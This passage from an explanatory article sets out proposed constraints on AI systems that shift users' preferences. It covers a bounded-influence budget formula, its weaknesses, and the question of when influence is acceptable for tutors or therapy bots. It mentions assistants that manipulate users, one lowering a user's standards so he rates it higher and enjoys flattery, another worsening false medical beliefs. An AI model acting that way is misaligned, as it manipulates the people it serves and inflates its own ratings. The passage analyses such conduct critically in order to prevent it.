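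| Constraint | What it limits | What the system has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between short-term wants, goals, identity and values | Each of these layers, and how far they disagree |
| Reflective endorsement | Regret when the person looks back | How they will judge the whole period at its end |
| Bounded influence | Large or rapid shifts in preferences | Preferences with the system and under a baseline |
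| Epistemic integrity | Growth in factual errors that shape preferences | The person's beliefs, and the facts |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options when preferences are unclear | What the person will later be able to do and want |

Bounded influence is the closest to the bounds discussed earlier. With $\pi_0$ as the baseline and $d$ as a measure of distance, the shift at time $t$ is

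$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

and the system must keep $\sum_t\Delta_t\le B$ and $\Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}$. The first condition is a budget for the whole period, and the second caps the shift at any one time.

The formula compares average preferences, so it could register no shift for an assistant that was equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes, as in the definition of influence at the start of this section, would catch this. A lasting change also counts against the budget at every step. If the girl's new taste for mathematics counts as a shift of 0.1 and the budget is 5, she uses it up after 50 lessons, even if her taste stopped changing after the first. The result also depends largely on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for education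 might be a human tutor, in which case an AI tutor with the same effect would use none of the budget.

The constraints work better together than separately. Under reflective endorsement alone, the assistant that lowers its user's standards would pass, because the user judges it after his standards have dropped. Epistemic integrity would rule out an assistant that made the statin user's false beliefs worse, but not one that only taught him to enjoy flattery. Bounded influence might prevent that, provided the system can measure the change in his preferences.

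Kanwal and Tran do not specify the layers, distances, thresholds or baseline, and they report no experiment. The 2022 penalty has been tested, but only with simulated users of a recommender system.

### Assistants that are supposed to change people

One objection is that every useful assistant changes its user. A tutor has failed if its pupils' interests and abilities stay the same, and many people use a therapy chatbot because they want to change. Kanwal and Tran agree that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and Carroll and colleagues note that influencing users may be the main reason to build a system for education or therapy.

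The objection defeats any rule that forbids all influence, but it doesn't make all influence acceptable. Whether a change is acceptable depends partly on whether the person asked for it and could stop it, and partly on how the developer measures success. An outside examiner can check whether the girl has learned mathematics, and her new enthusiasm for the tutor won't raise her mark. For the man who became easier to please, only his own rating improved, and the assistant had helped to inflate it. Developers can reduce the incentive to change users in this way by judging an assistant on results that don't improve when users lower their standards, such as the accuracy of its medical answers.

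This works less well for music, novels or conversation, where the person's enjoyment is most of what matters. In these areas, an assistant could occasionally offer something outside the user's profile and let them decide, which at least gives their preferences a chance to develop. Kanwal and Tran think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a recipe helper used once a month would need much less scrutiny than a companion with years of memories.

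A strict limit can also protect the wrong preferences. If someone is addicted to gambling, an assistant that keeps them close to the path they would have followed without it leaves the addiction alone. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate in such cases, and that helping the person may require more influence.
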